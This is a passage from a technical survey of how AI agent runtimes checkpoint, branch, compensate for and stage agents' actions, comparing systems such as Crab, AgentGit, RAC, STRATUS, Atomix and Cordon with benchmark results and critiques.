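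Crab uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to detect how each turn changes files, processes and memory. It then decides whether to checkpoint the files, the processes, both or neither. Crab also relays messages between the agent and the model, so it can tell when a turn ends and save the checkpoint while the agent waits for the next reply. It schedules this work across all the sandboxes on a server, giving priority to checkpoints that would otherwise hold up an agent.

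Daytona, a sandbox provider, illustrates the effect with 100 turns of the coding agent Claude Code. Crab took no checkpoint after 87 of them, saved only the files after five and saved everything after eight. For example, a text search needed no checkpoint, but upgrading a package did.

In Wu, Chang and colleagues' main evaluation, Crab recovered correctly in every case. Recovery from the conversation alone succeeded on 8% to 13% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and recovery from the conversation and files succeeded on 28% to 42%. With one crash per task, runs under Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or checkpoints. A full checkpoint after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a server.

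If Crab's monitor misses a change, no saved copy will contain it, a risk that full checkpoints avoid. The perfect recovery rate is good evidence that such misses were rare in the two benchmarks Wu, Chang and colleagues used, both of which consist of software and command-line work.

### Several attempts from one checkpoint

A checkpoint can also serve as a common starting point for several attempts. If an agent proposes three fixes for a bug, the runtime can create three branches from that checkpoint, test one fix in each, and keep the best. The other two are discarded and leave no files in the main workspace.

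Wang and Zheng define rules for branching a workspace. The original workspace is read-only while branches exist. Each branch has its own copy-on-write layer and is isolated from the others. When one branch commits, the system applies its deletions and changed files to the original, and every other branch becomes invalid because the state it started from is out of date. When a branch aborts, the system discards its layer and the others continue. Branches can be nested, and each nested branch commits to its parent.

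The BranchFS filesystem implements the part of the design that handles files. On a laptop-class processor, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. BranchFS read files at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 on an ordinary filesystem. A faster mode for unmodified files reached 7,236 MB per second. These tests did not involve an agent.

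Keeping the first branch to commit is simple, but the first fix to pass the tests may not be the best one, so Wang and Zheng's software library can also score all the attempts before committing one. BranchFS cannot combine two branches, even if they changed different files, and it does not stop programs that an abandoned branch has started. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux operation, branch(), that would end those programs and could also copy memory, but they have not built it. Discarding a branch does not take back messages it has already sent to outside services.

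DeltaBox branches running processes too. It created up to 64 copies from one template, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by running many attempts from the same state and rewarding the successful ones. *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, describes a common interface to several checkpoint tools that lets developers switch tools without rewriting the agent.

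Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, calculate how much work branching can save. AgentGit borrows Git's commands but applies them to an agent's session: the conversation, the record of tool calls, environment variables and intermediate reasoning. Suppose a task has n steps and step i has xᵢ options. Trying every combination from the beginning requires

n × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ steps.

If the agent can return to a checkpoint after each step, it has to run each shared beginning only once, and the total falls to

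x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…xₙ steps.

If a four-step task has one option for the first step and two for each of the others, there are eight combinations. Trying them all takes 32 steps without checkpoints and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 steps with them, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the earlier steps that combinations share. With two options at each of ten steps, the totals are 10,240 and 2,046. These totals treat every step as the same amount of work and leave out the work of saving and restoring checkpoints.

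Li and colleagues tested AgentGit, which runs on top of the widely used agent framework LangGraph. The test was a four-step task that retrieved paper abstracts and wrote a report about them, comparing different prompts along the way. AgentGit finished faster than LangGraph alone and two other frameworks, AutoGen and Agno. Li and colleagues attribute the time saved over LangGraph to running branches in parallel. AgentGit used far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than AutoGen and Agno, but almost the same number as LangGraph alone, which can already return to an earlier step. The task only read abstracts and produced text, so it did not test whether AgentGit can restore files or processes.

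Planarian stores a description of each saved state and the outcomes of earlier attempts that started from it. It keeps these notes outside the saved state so that a restore does not erase the evidence of failed attempts. After a restore, it gives the notes to the model.

### Two agents in one workspace

Separate branches protect agents from each other's rollbacks, but agents often share a folder. Suppose the runtime saves a checkpoint of a shared folder at 10:00. Agent A then breaks a configuration file, and agent B adds a sales report. If the operator undoes A's mistake by restoring the checkpoint, B's report disappears too, because restoring the whole folder to its 10:00 state removes both agents' changes. B's conversation still includes a record of the report, so B may refer to it or try to send it.

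If each agent has its own branch, the operator can roll back A without affecting B. Keeping both agents' work is harder. Under Wang and Zheng's rules, B's branch becomes invalid as soon as A commits, even if the two agents were doing unrelated jobs, so the rules suit competing attempts at one task. For agents with different tasks, separate Git branches work better because Git can combine changes to different files, although somebody still has to resolve conflicting edits to the same lines.

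Xu and colleagues describe a choice that the operator must make because no checkpoint tool can, which is how much of one agent's unfinished work the others should see. If agents see only committed work, rolling one back cannot invalidate what the others have done, but they may discover conflicts late. If agent B can build on agent A's unfinished work, they can collaborate more closely. But if B has written a sales report from figures that A had not yet committed, rolling back A means also undoing or rechecking B's report.

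## How are calls to outside services reversed?

An operator can't restore a hotel's database from a checkpoint, so to compensate for a booking, the agent's runtime has to send the hotel a cancellation request and accept the hotel's terms. A saga's programmer defines the compensations in advance, but the runtime has to build its list of them while the agent works.

### The compensation algorithm

The runtime sees every tool call, so it can keep the list without the model's help:

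1. Before a call, the runtime writes a log record with the tool's name and inputs and marks it as pending.
2. If the call succeeds, the runtime marks the record as completed and adds the result, including any identifier that the inverse will need, such as a booking reference.
3. It links the call to its inverse, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and to the earlier calls on which it depended.
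4. If a later call fails for good, the runtime works backwards through the completed calls. It reverses each one only after reversing everything that depended on it.
5. After each successful compensation it updates the record, so that it can continue from the same place if it crashes.

In the travel example, the car booking fails after the other three calls have succeeded. Working backwards through the log gives this sequence:

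| Completed call | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email a confirmation | Send a correction | The client has both emails |
| Book a hotel for $300 | Cancel the booking | $260 comes back |
| Book a flight for $400 | Cancel the booking | $400 comes back |

The client recovers $660 of the $700 and loses the $40 fee. The first email stays in the client's mailbox, and the correction helps only if the client reads it before acting on the confirmation.

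This order is wrong for a correction that promises $660 in refunds. The correction should go out last, because the refunds aren't certain until the hotel and the airline confirm them. The runtime can't derive this rule from the log, because the log records the dependencies of the original calls and the correction is a new message with its own dependencies.

Many tasks both call outside services and change local files. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching one transaction identifier to every call in a task, so that the runtime can find the task's changes in every system. The runtime would then restore a snapshot in systems that keep versions and run a compensating action in those that don't.

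### Acting first and checking afterwards

If an agent's actions can be undone, a person can check them afterwards instead of beforehand. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, though they accept that for something like an audit report the process may matter more. Letting the agent act first is reasonable only if the user can reverse the result or has limited the possible damage.

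GoEX, a runtime by Patil and colleagues, keeps a table of known inverses called the Reversion Set. If the table has no entry for a call to a web service, GoEX asks a language model to write one, and later records whether it worked. They describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. A developer who needs more certainty can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the model to the calls it contains. The tool's name may not be enough to identify the inverse. To reverse a Slack message, for example, the runtime has to know which message to delete.

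For databases and files, the user can choose between a generated inverse and versioning, which uses an open database transaction or a Git repository. GoEX tests generated inverses before relying on them. The model writes a small imitation of the database, GoEX runs the action and its inverse on it in a container, and the user sees the outcome. This test can catch an inverse that plainly fails, but the same model writes the inverse and the imitation, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

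The design includes no such test for web services, so a generated inverse first runs on the real booking or message. One mistake does little harm if the result is a stray Slack message, but a lot if it is a $50,000 order.

When no inverse exists, GoEX limits what the agent can access. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to a bank account. GoEX chooses which credentials to provide by searching the user's request for the name of a service. This test is crude because a request can mention a service without needing access to it. Patil and colleagues released the software but reported no measurements of how well it works.

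### Giving the checking to another agent

SagaLLM leaves much of the checking to software. Chang and Geng illustrate it with a round trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A person approves the itinerary, and a language model turns it into a workflow of five bookings. For each booking, the model creates one agent to make it and another to compensate for it, and defines the log entries the second agent will need.

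A separate validation agent, which can see the whole history, checks each result before the workflow commits it. For example, it checks that the hotels cover every night and that the total stays within the budget. If it rejects a result, compensation begins.

SagaLLM records dependencies as a set of triples:

D = {(oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ)}, where operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ

After a failure, it follows these links to find the smallest set of affected operations, compensates for them in reverse order and replans that part of the trip. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the return flight may have to change, but the Berlin booking can stay.

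Chang and Geng claim more for compensation than it can provide. They state that the system returns to its starting state after a sequence fails, which can't be true if a hotel keeps a cancellation fee. They also promise that agents working at the same time will produce the same final state as if they had worked one after another, which ordinary sagas don't guarantee.

Their experiments used four models and problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark of planning under disruption. In one problem, a family near Boston has to have Thanksgiving dinner ready by 6 p.m., but a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan violated four constraints in its instructions: it left the oven unattended, halved the driving time to the airport, cut the preparation of the side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes, and moved dinner to 6:30. This supports having something other than the planning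 model check the plan. But the problem only involves a schedule, so it can't show whether an agent would cancel a real booking correctly.

### Retry, then an alternative, then rollback

A simpler design lets the agent work as usual and puts recovery in a separate layer. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe such a layer, which developers can attach to common agent frameworks without rewriting the agent. It logs every tool call. When one fails, it does the following:

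1. If the error looks temporary, RAC repeats the call, with a pause between attempts.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries it.
3. If that fails too, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order.

RAC then adds a report to the conversation describing what happened, so the agent can continue with an accurate history. In the travel example, the agent might find a car from another company and avoid the $40 fee. If RAC has to roll back, it rolls back everything. If a failed hotel booking in Cologne triggered a rollback, RAC would also cancel the hotel in Berlin, which SagaLLM would try to keep. Perera and colleagues accept this because they think that, by the time rollback starts, a partial rollback followed by another attempt has little chance of success.

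They compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary LangGraph agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. They could not run SagaLLM's published code without errors and received no reply from its authors, so they used a version they had repaired themselves.

On the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in every domain. The ordinary agent succeeded on 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. However, the benchmark can count a run as a success if the agent leaves no partial changes behind and hands the customer to a human. In telecom, the only domain where the benchmark reports completed tasks separately, RAC completed 99% and SagaLLM 2%. RAC used about 176,000 tokens per telecom task and SagaLLM about 100,000.

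Perera and colleagues also wrote three problems with failures that the instructions don't mention. Each system attempted each problem three times:

| Failure | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
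| Total, out of 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The total of eight is better evidence for RAC's retries than for its rollback. RAC ran no compensations in the two machine problems, so only the flight problem tested whether it could reverse completed calls. It succeeded there in two runs of three, with 15 compensations recorded where two would have been enough. When Perera and colleagues repeated the flight problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs.

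Replanning can trigger many unnecessary compensations, and real hotels might charge a fee for each one. With the usual limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times on the permanent breakdown, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

Few researchers measure recovery. *Always-On Agents* identifies this as the most serious gap in the literature it covers, which also has no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

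RAC can only respond to detected failures. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, a summary from WSO2, the software company behind the project, limits the guarantee to detectable failures of operations that can be reversed or compensated. If the agent books the wrong week and every call succeeds, RAC does nothing unless the developer has added a check for that kind of mistake.

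### A repair must not leave the system worse

A runtime can measure the system before and after a group of actions and undo the group if the measurement gets worse, rather than waiting for an error message. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for agents that repair failures in cloud services without human help. Two agents with read-only access detect and diagnose problems, a third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

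STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, each with the resource it changed and that resource's earlier state. To roll back, its undo agent reverses the actions one at a time, starting with the most recent. This is easier on a cloud platform such as Kubernetes than with an airline. Kubernetes accepts a description of the desired state and works towards it, so the undo agent can submit the earlier description.

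Chen and colleagues call their rule Transactional No-Regression. It starts from a measure of severity for each state s:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V the set of violated service agreements and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. A transaction consists of at most 20 commands and takes the system from the state s_pre to the state s_post. The rule is:

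- Commit if the system has not crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre).
- Otherwise, abort and restore s_pre.

Suppose the severity is b when STRATUS detects the failure. If only one agent can make changes at a time and undo always restores s_pre exactly, then the severity μ(s) is at most b in every state between transactions. This follows by induction. The first state has severity b, and reads don't change the state. A committed transaction can't raise the severity, and an aborted one returns the system to an earlier state, where the severity was already at most b.

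Severity may rise during a transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the repair commits. In another, the agent installs a faulty software image and severity climbs from 15 to 24 to 30. STRATUS aborts the transaction, and severity returns to 15.

The guarantee hides the peak of 30 only from the other agents, so customers using the service at that moment can still suffer the outage. The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while agents read from it, but a real fault may spread in the meantime. μ covers only alerts, agreements and machines, so a repair that deleted customer records without setting off an alert could commit.

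Rollback depends on undoing each action exactly, so STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo operation. It also replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and interactions with outside systems.

They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. STRATUS solved nine, and the best of the other agents solved six. They also removed parts of the design to see what mattered:

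| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Compared with a single attempt, retrying from the damaged state solved only one more problem, while retrying after undo solved seven more. Thirteen problems is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference is large, and the comparison isolates the effect of undo, which RAC's tests do not.

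Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. In eight problems, however, it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when the affected component restarted. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix persistent faults, such as a wrong setting. *AOI* (2026) criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. The rival system it describes gives observation and execution to separate components with different permissions.

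### Who should supply the inverse?

The four designs get their inverses from different places, and they also treat a call without one differently:

| System | Source of the inverse | If a call has no inverse |
|---|---|---|
| GoEX | A developer's table or a language model | Limits the agent's access |
| SagaLLM | A language model | Creates a compensation agent for every step anyway |
| STRATUS | Undo operations built into its tools, with recorded earlier states | Refuses the call |
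| RAC | The developer, the tool's description or a language model | Assumes the call had no effect |

RAC's assumption fits the travel example poorly because, if RAC finds no inverse for sending an email, it treats the email as harmless and finishes the rollback without a correction. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless operations, such as printing text to a screen, have no inverse, and stopping for each one would disrupt normal work. STRATUS's rule is safer, but it would prevent an agent from sending the confirmation at all.

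A language model can propose an inverse for a tool when nobody has specified one, which is useful when an agent has hundreds of tools. But it can choose the wrong tool or pass the wrong booking reference. Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for depending on a model for this, yet in most of their own tests RAC used a model to find inverses and their inputs. They also tested hand-specified inverses on several problems, and both kinds succeeded in every run listed. They list no result with hand-specified inverses for the flight problem, where a wrong inverse would have done the most damage.

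A developer's table avoids these guesses, but every application needs its own, and somebody has to update it when a service changes. RAC can also read the inverse from a tool's MCP description, through an added field that names the compensating tool. The tool's developer fills in this field once for everybody. WSO2 considers this the best arrangement, with a language model supplying only the inputs. MCP's four standard hints don't name a compensating tool. The added field does, but it doesn't give the cost of a cancellation or the deadline for one.

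The service itself is the best source for those terms. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command shell that accepts ordinary language, proposes that services offer an "undo stub" for each operation. The service's developers would write this routine, which reverses the operation as far as the service allows. Each reply would also include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it. For example, a cloud provider might let a customer shut down a rented server but not refund the payment.

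A service that calls other services would combine their limits with its own. For deadlines, it would return the earliest:

D = min(D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ)

where D₀ is the service's own deadline and D₁ to Dₙ are those of the services it called. Suppose a travel site books a flight that the customer can cancel until noon on Thursday and a hotel room that the customer can cancel until 6 p.m. on Wednesday. If the site has no earlier limit of its own, it returns Wednesday at 6 p.m. After that the customer could still cancel the flight, but not the whole trip.

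Gyawali and colleagues propose this for future interfaces and have not tested it. Companies would have to do a lot of work to support it, and they may have little reason to make cancellation easier. Still, no other design here gives the runtime a deadline it can act on.

### When a compensation goes wrong

A compensation is another call to an outside service, so it can fail like any other. If the hotel's system is down, the runtime can keep trying, as long as it stores the unfinished cancellation somewhere that survives a crash. The company Restate, whose software keeps such records, shows how to do this with a booking agent in *Rollback on Failures*. RAC instead sends the user an error report, and in its published pseudocode the rollback ends at the first compensation that fails. In the travel example, a failed hotel cancellation would leave the $400 flight booked as well, even though the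 airline would have refunded it. It would be better to continue with any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one and give a person a list of what remains.

Retries can make a compensation run twice. For example, if the hotel cancels the room but the connection drops before it replies, the runtime sends the request again. Cancelling a particular booking is safe to repeat if the runtime treats "no such booking" as success, and Restate advises developers to write compensations this way. A request to refund $400 is not safe to repeat, because the second request may pay out another $400. Similarly, repeating the compensation in the earlier saga example would release a second seat. Such compensations need an idempotency key, just as the original payment did.

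If the reply to the original booking is lost, a runtime that learns the booking reference only from that reply can't cancel the booking. Restate's example avoids this by choosing the identifier in advance and adding the cancellation to the list before it sends the booking. The cancellation can then run even if nobody knows whether the booking went through, so it must also work when no booking was made.

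Finally, a compensation can come too late. A runtime that spends two days looking for another car may save the trip, or it may miss the hotel's cancellation deadline and lose $300 instead of $40. According to WSO2, RAC does not yet account for cancellation costs. *Tracking State Footprints* lists whether to roll back or let the agent attempt a repair as an open research question. If the runtime knows the deadlines, it can at least check the earliest one before each new attempt and ask the client for a decision while a full cancellation is still possible.

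## Can effects be held back until they are safe to release?

Staging delays an effect until its transaction commits. In the travel example, the client receives an email confirming a trip that then falls through, and compensation can only add a second email correcting the first. The runtime could have avoided both emails by waiting for the car booking to succeed before sending the confirmation.

### Holding the email

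A staged email goes through four steps:

1. The agent calls the email tool in the usual way.
2. The runtime records the recipient and the text but does not contact the mail server.
3. It tells the agent that the email is in a queue.
4. If the transaction commits, the runtime sends the email. If the transaction aborts, the runtime deletes it.

With the email staged, the failed trip ends differently:

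| Tool call | During the task | After the car booking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $400 | The airline confirms | The runtime cancels, and $400 comes back |
| Book a hotel for $300 | The hotel confirms | The runtime cancels, and $260 comes back |
| Email a confirmation | The email waits in the queue | The runtime deletes it, and the client receives nothing |
| Book a car | The booking fails | There is nothing to undo |

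The client still loses the $40 fee, because the runtime made the two bookings immediately. It could have held the bookings too, but then the agent would not have learned whether a room was available or what it cost, and another guest might have taken the room before the transaction committed.

Gray's design already held some actions until commit, and web services use a version of this idea called the transactional outbox. *Semantic transactions*, a post on the blog latentdynamics, explains that the outbox is needed because a service can't update its own database and notify another system in one atomic step. Instead, the service writes the notification into its own database, in the same transaction as the update, and sends it afterwards. A crash may delay the notification, but the update and the notification are always saved together or not at all.

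### Continuing without the real reply

The drawback of staging is that the agent must work without the tool's real reply. If it misspells the client's email address, a direct call may return an error that the agent can fix. A staged call only confirms that the email is in the queue, and the error appears at commit, by which time the agent may have finished its work.

Some tasks can't continue without a reply. Suppose the agent emails the client to ask which of two hotels to book. The runtime won't send the question until the transaction commits, and the agent can't finish the transaction until it has the answer, so the developer has to end one transaction when the question goes out and begin another when the answer arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues let whoever connects their runtime, Atomix, to an agent decide where transactions begin and end. They recommend a transaction that covers one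 phase of the agent's work, such as reading, planning and writing, rather than a single call or a long workflow.

Staging therefore suits messages that report a result better than messages that begin a conversation.

### How Atomix decides when to commit

If only one agent is running, the runtime can commit a transaction once all its calls have succeeded. With several agents, another agent may be halfway through changing the same record, so Atomix makes each transaction wait until earlier work on the same resources has finished.

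Every tool needs an adapter, a piece of code that tells Atomix which resources a call touches, how to recognise a repeated call and how to reverse the effect. The adapter also puts each effect into one of three main classes, which are a form of reversibility label:

| Class | Example | During the transaction | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable booking | Runs immediately and returns the real reply | Becomes final | Atomix runs the compensation |
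| Bufferable | A write to a local file | Waits, and the agent receives a placeholder reply | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a money transfer | Waits, and the agent receives a placeholder reply | Runs | Atomix discards it |

Reversible effects keep the weakness of sagas, because others can see a booking that Atomix may later cancel.

Four further terms describe how Atomix orders transactions:

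- An **epoch** is a number from a counter that always increases. Each tool call receives the next one.
- A **scope** is the name of a resource, such as order 17. Atomix records the scopes that a transaction has read as well as those it may change.
- **Sealing** closes a transaction. The orchestrator, the program that schedules the agents' work, seals a transaction when no call is still running. If a call then tries to add another resource or effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.
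- A **frontier** is a number attached to one resource that marks how far work on it has finished. The orchestrator may advance frontier(r) to e only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted.

Let R(T) be all the resources that transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be the highest epoch among its calls. After sealing, T may commit only if

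frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T).

Sealing has to come first, because otherwise R(T) could still grow after the check. The frontier depends only on transactions with lower epochs, so a transaction never waits for itself.

Atomix then checks the version number it keeps for each resource and aborts the transaction if anything the transaction read has since changed. It can also run a pre-commit hook, a test that the developer writes for the application.

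### Two agents and one order

Suppose a customer asks one agent to cancel order 17 while the customer's partner asks another agent to change its delivery address. The adapter for the shop's database classifies both changes as bufferable, so Atomix holds them until commit.

| Epoch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads order 17 at version 7 |
| 2 | Agent B reads order 17 at version 7 |
| 3 | Agent A requests the cancellation |
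| 4 | Agent B requests the new address |

The orchestrator seals both transactions, with e(A) = 3 and e(B) = 4. No unfinished transaction on the order has an epoch below 3, so the orchestrator advances the frontier to 3 and A commits. The shop cancels the order, and the order's version becomes 8.

Now that A has finished, the frontier can advance to 4 and B meets the commit rule. But B read version 7, which A's commit has since replaced, so Atomix aborts B and schedules a retry. On the retry, agent B sees that the order no longer exists and can tell the partner, instead of changing the address on a cancelled order. If A had aborted, the version would have stayed at 7 and Atomix would have committed B's address change.

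Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with four agents that sent cancellations and address changes for the same orders. They counted how often the system committed two changes that contradicted each other, and averaged over 100 runs:

| Method | Contradictions per run | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| No transactions | 4.97 | 0 ms |
| A lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| A lock during the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms |
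| Optimistic check | 0 | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |

Locking each call hardly helps, because the lock is released while the agent is thinking, which is when the other agent changes the order. Locking the whole workflow is safe but makes agents wait even when their orders are unrelated. In a version with 64 agents on separate orders, a single global lock made each task wait about 2.4 seconds, while Atomix added no waiting.

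The optimistic check lets agents work without locks and rejects a write if the record has changed since the agent read it. In tests with four agents and GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the check rejected about three writes per run. Mohammadi and colleagues treat these rejections as a drawback and report none for Atomix. But Atomix also aborts stale work before retrying it, so its agents may still have to repeat work.

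Atomix was also tested with parts removed one at a time. When it stopped recording what agents had read, or stopped checking whether those reads were stale, contradictions returned to more than 4.8 per run. The frontier alone puts commits in order, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on old information.

### Recovery from injected faults

In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and made each tool call fail with a fixed probability. Some calls failed before taking effect, some took effect but the reply was lost, and some ran twice. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

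| Method | No faults, out of 10 | 10% fault rate, out of 30 | 30% fault rate, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 6 | 22 | 17 |
| Checkpoint replay | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Six other methods | 5 or 6 | 7 to 12 | 0 to 2 |

Checkpoint replay restores the workflow to a saved state and repeats the calls from there. The six other methods, including sagas, the optimistic check and an agent with no transactions, succeeded in only 0% to 7% of runs at the 30% fault rate.

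The one-run difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is no evidence that Atomix recovers better. In a larger comparison at the 10% fault rate, Atomix had 67 clean successes in 114 runs and checkpoint replay had 61, still a statistical tie. The two methods were also close on WebArena and OSWorld, benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop programs.

Atomix's large lead over the other methods depends on how the faults arrive. When Mohammadi and colleagues grouped faults into bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and the agent without transactions in 18. They explain that bursts give each task fewer separate failures to survive. They also say the fault rate is meant to stress the systems, not to estimate how often real tools fail. They wrote the competing methods themselves instead of running existing products.

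### How many invalid emails escaped?

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ much more when the task includes an email. Mohammadi and colleagues built a workflow that mixes reversible and irreversible calls and connected it to a real message receiver. They forced the transaction to abort 100 times for each of five reasons: a tool failure, a timeout, a stale read, a veto from the pre-commit hook, and the choice of a competing plan. Because every transaction was meant to abort, any message sent in these 500 trials was invalid.

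| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

In another 500 trials the message was valid, and every method delivered it every time, so Atomix did not avoid sending invalid messages by blocking everything. Sagas sent an invalid message in every case except the veto, because they cannot recall a sent message. Checkpoint replay sent an invalid message after each tool failure and timeout.

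The zero follows from the design, because a message that stays in the queue until commit can't go out before an abort. The 300 is more informative for an operator. A wrong label on the email tool removes the protection without any visible error, and the earlier evidence on reversibility labels gives little reason to assume that developers will always label tools correctly.

Two simpler methods also scored zero. Try-Confirm-Cancel needs three routines for each tool, which make, confirm and cancel a provisional reservation. The other combines a lock and a log with a separate rule for each irreversible tool. Both work only if the developer has written the routines or rule for the email tool. When Mohammadi and colleagues connected only the database calls to Try-Confirm-Cancel, messages from discarded plans went out.

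They argue that Atomix needs less code, at about 17 lines per tool compared with 50 for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 30 for the lock and log. This leaves out the transaction manager that all the tools share. With their own figures for both parts, the totals for 20 tools are:

| Method | Shared code | Code for 20 tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, log and rollback | 168 lines | 600 lines | 768 lines |
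| Atomix | 500 lines | 340 lines | 840 lines |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 115 lines | 1,000 lines | 1,115 lines |

By this count, Atomix becomes the shortest option at 26 tools. A developer who installs the published runtime doesn't have to write the shared part, but must still make the orchestrator seal transactions and advance frontiers correctly.

In a final test, four agents competed over two orders, 30% of calls failed, and each task ended with an irreversible confirmation. Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs, Try-Confirm-Cancel in 63%, and the optimistic check and the workflow lock in 62% each, which is a statistical tie. The lock and log fell to 24%, about the same as sagas and checkpoint replay.

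An operator with one agent and a few tools could therefore get most of the benefit from a saga and a simple queue for outgoing messages. Atomix is more useful when many agents share records and also send messages.

### The cost of stale-read checks

Atomix aborts a transaction if anything it read has changed, even if the change is irrelevant to the transaction. If a clerk adds a note to order 17 while an agent is updating the order's address, the order's version number goes up and the agent has to start again.

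Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this happens. They used 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and changed the state between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the operation unsafe. For example, a data snapshot might fail its validation just before the agent promotes it to live use. Others were harmless, such as an audit entry on the same snapshot. They ran the operations on Postgres with three kinds of check:

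| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record's version is the same | 80% |
| The conditions for a safe write still hold | 0% |

None of the three let through an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. Across all the scripted trials, which included both safe and unsafe changes, the operation ended safely and successfully 74% of the time with the condition check and 38% with the version check.

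The condition check can catch only the hazards its conditions cover. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, the check missed all five. A version check needs no list of conditions, so it can stop a harmful change that nobody thought of if that change touches the same record.

A developer can put explicit conditions into Atomix's pre-commit hook, but Atomix checks versions before it runs the hook. The hook can therefore block a transaction that passed the version check, but it can't reverse the rejection of one that Atomix found stale.

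The experiments do support another of Atomix's choices, keeping the version numbers itself. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the number of the version it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that often wrote the wrong number. The rate was zero when the runtime recorded the version itself.

### Cordon: checking the whole task

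Committing transactions in the right order doesn't make their contents acceptable. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 semantically invalid transactions, and it committed them all. It committed none once someone had written a suitable pre-commit hook.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of check central to its design. Its example is an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret API key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each call is reasonable by itself, but the key may pass from the logs into the summary and then into the message.

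Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and keeps three kinds of record while the agent works.

**Shadow files.** When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon applies the change to a private view of the workspace that only the agent can see. On commit, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real workspace, and on abort it discards the view. To run a shell command, Cordon copies the working folder and applies the shadow changes to the copy. Commands therefore take longer to start in a large folder, a delay that copy-on-write avoids.

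The **effect outbox** holds messages and requests to outside services until Cordon sends them. Each entry records the destination, the contents, an idempotency key, the approval it needs and whether Cordon has sent it.

**The lineage graph.** Cordon gives every tool result an identifier and records which later results, files and messages depend on it. In the example, the graph contains the path

log contents → summary → Slack message.

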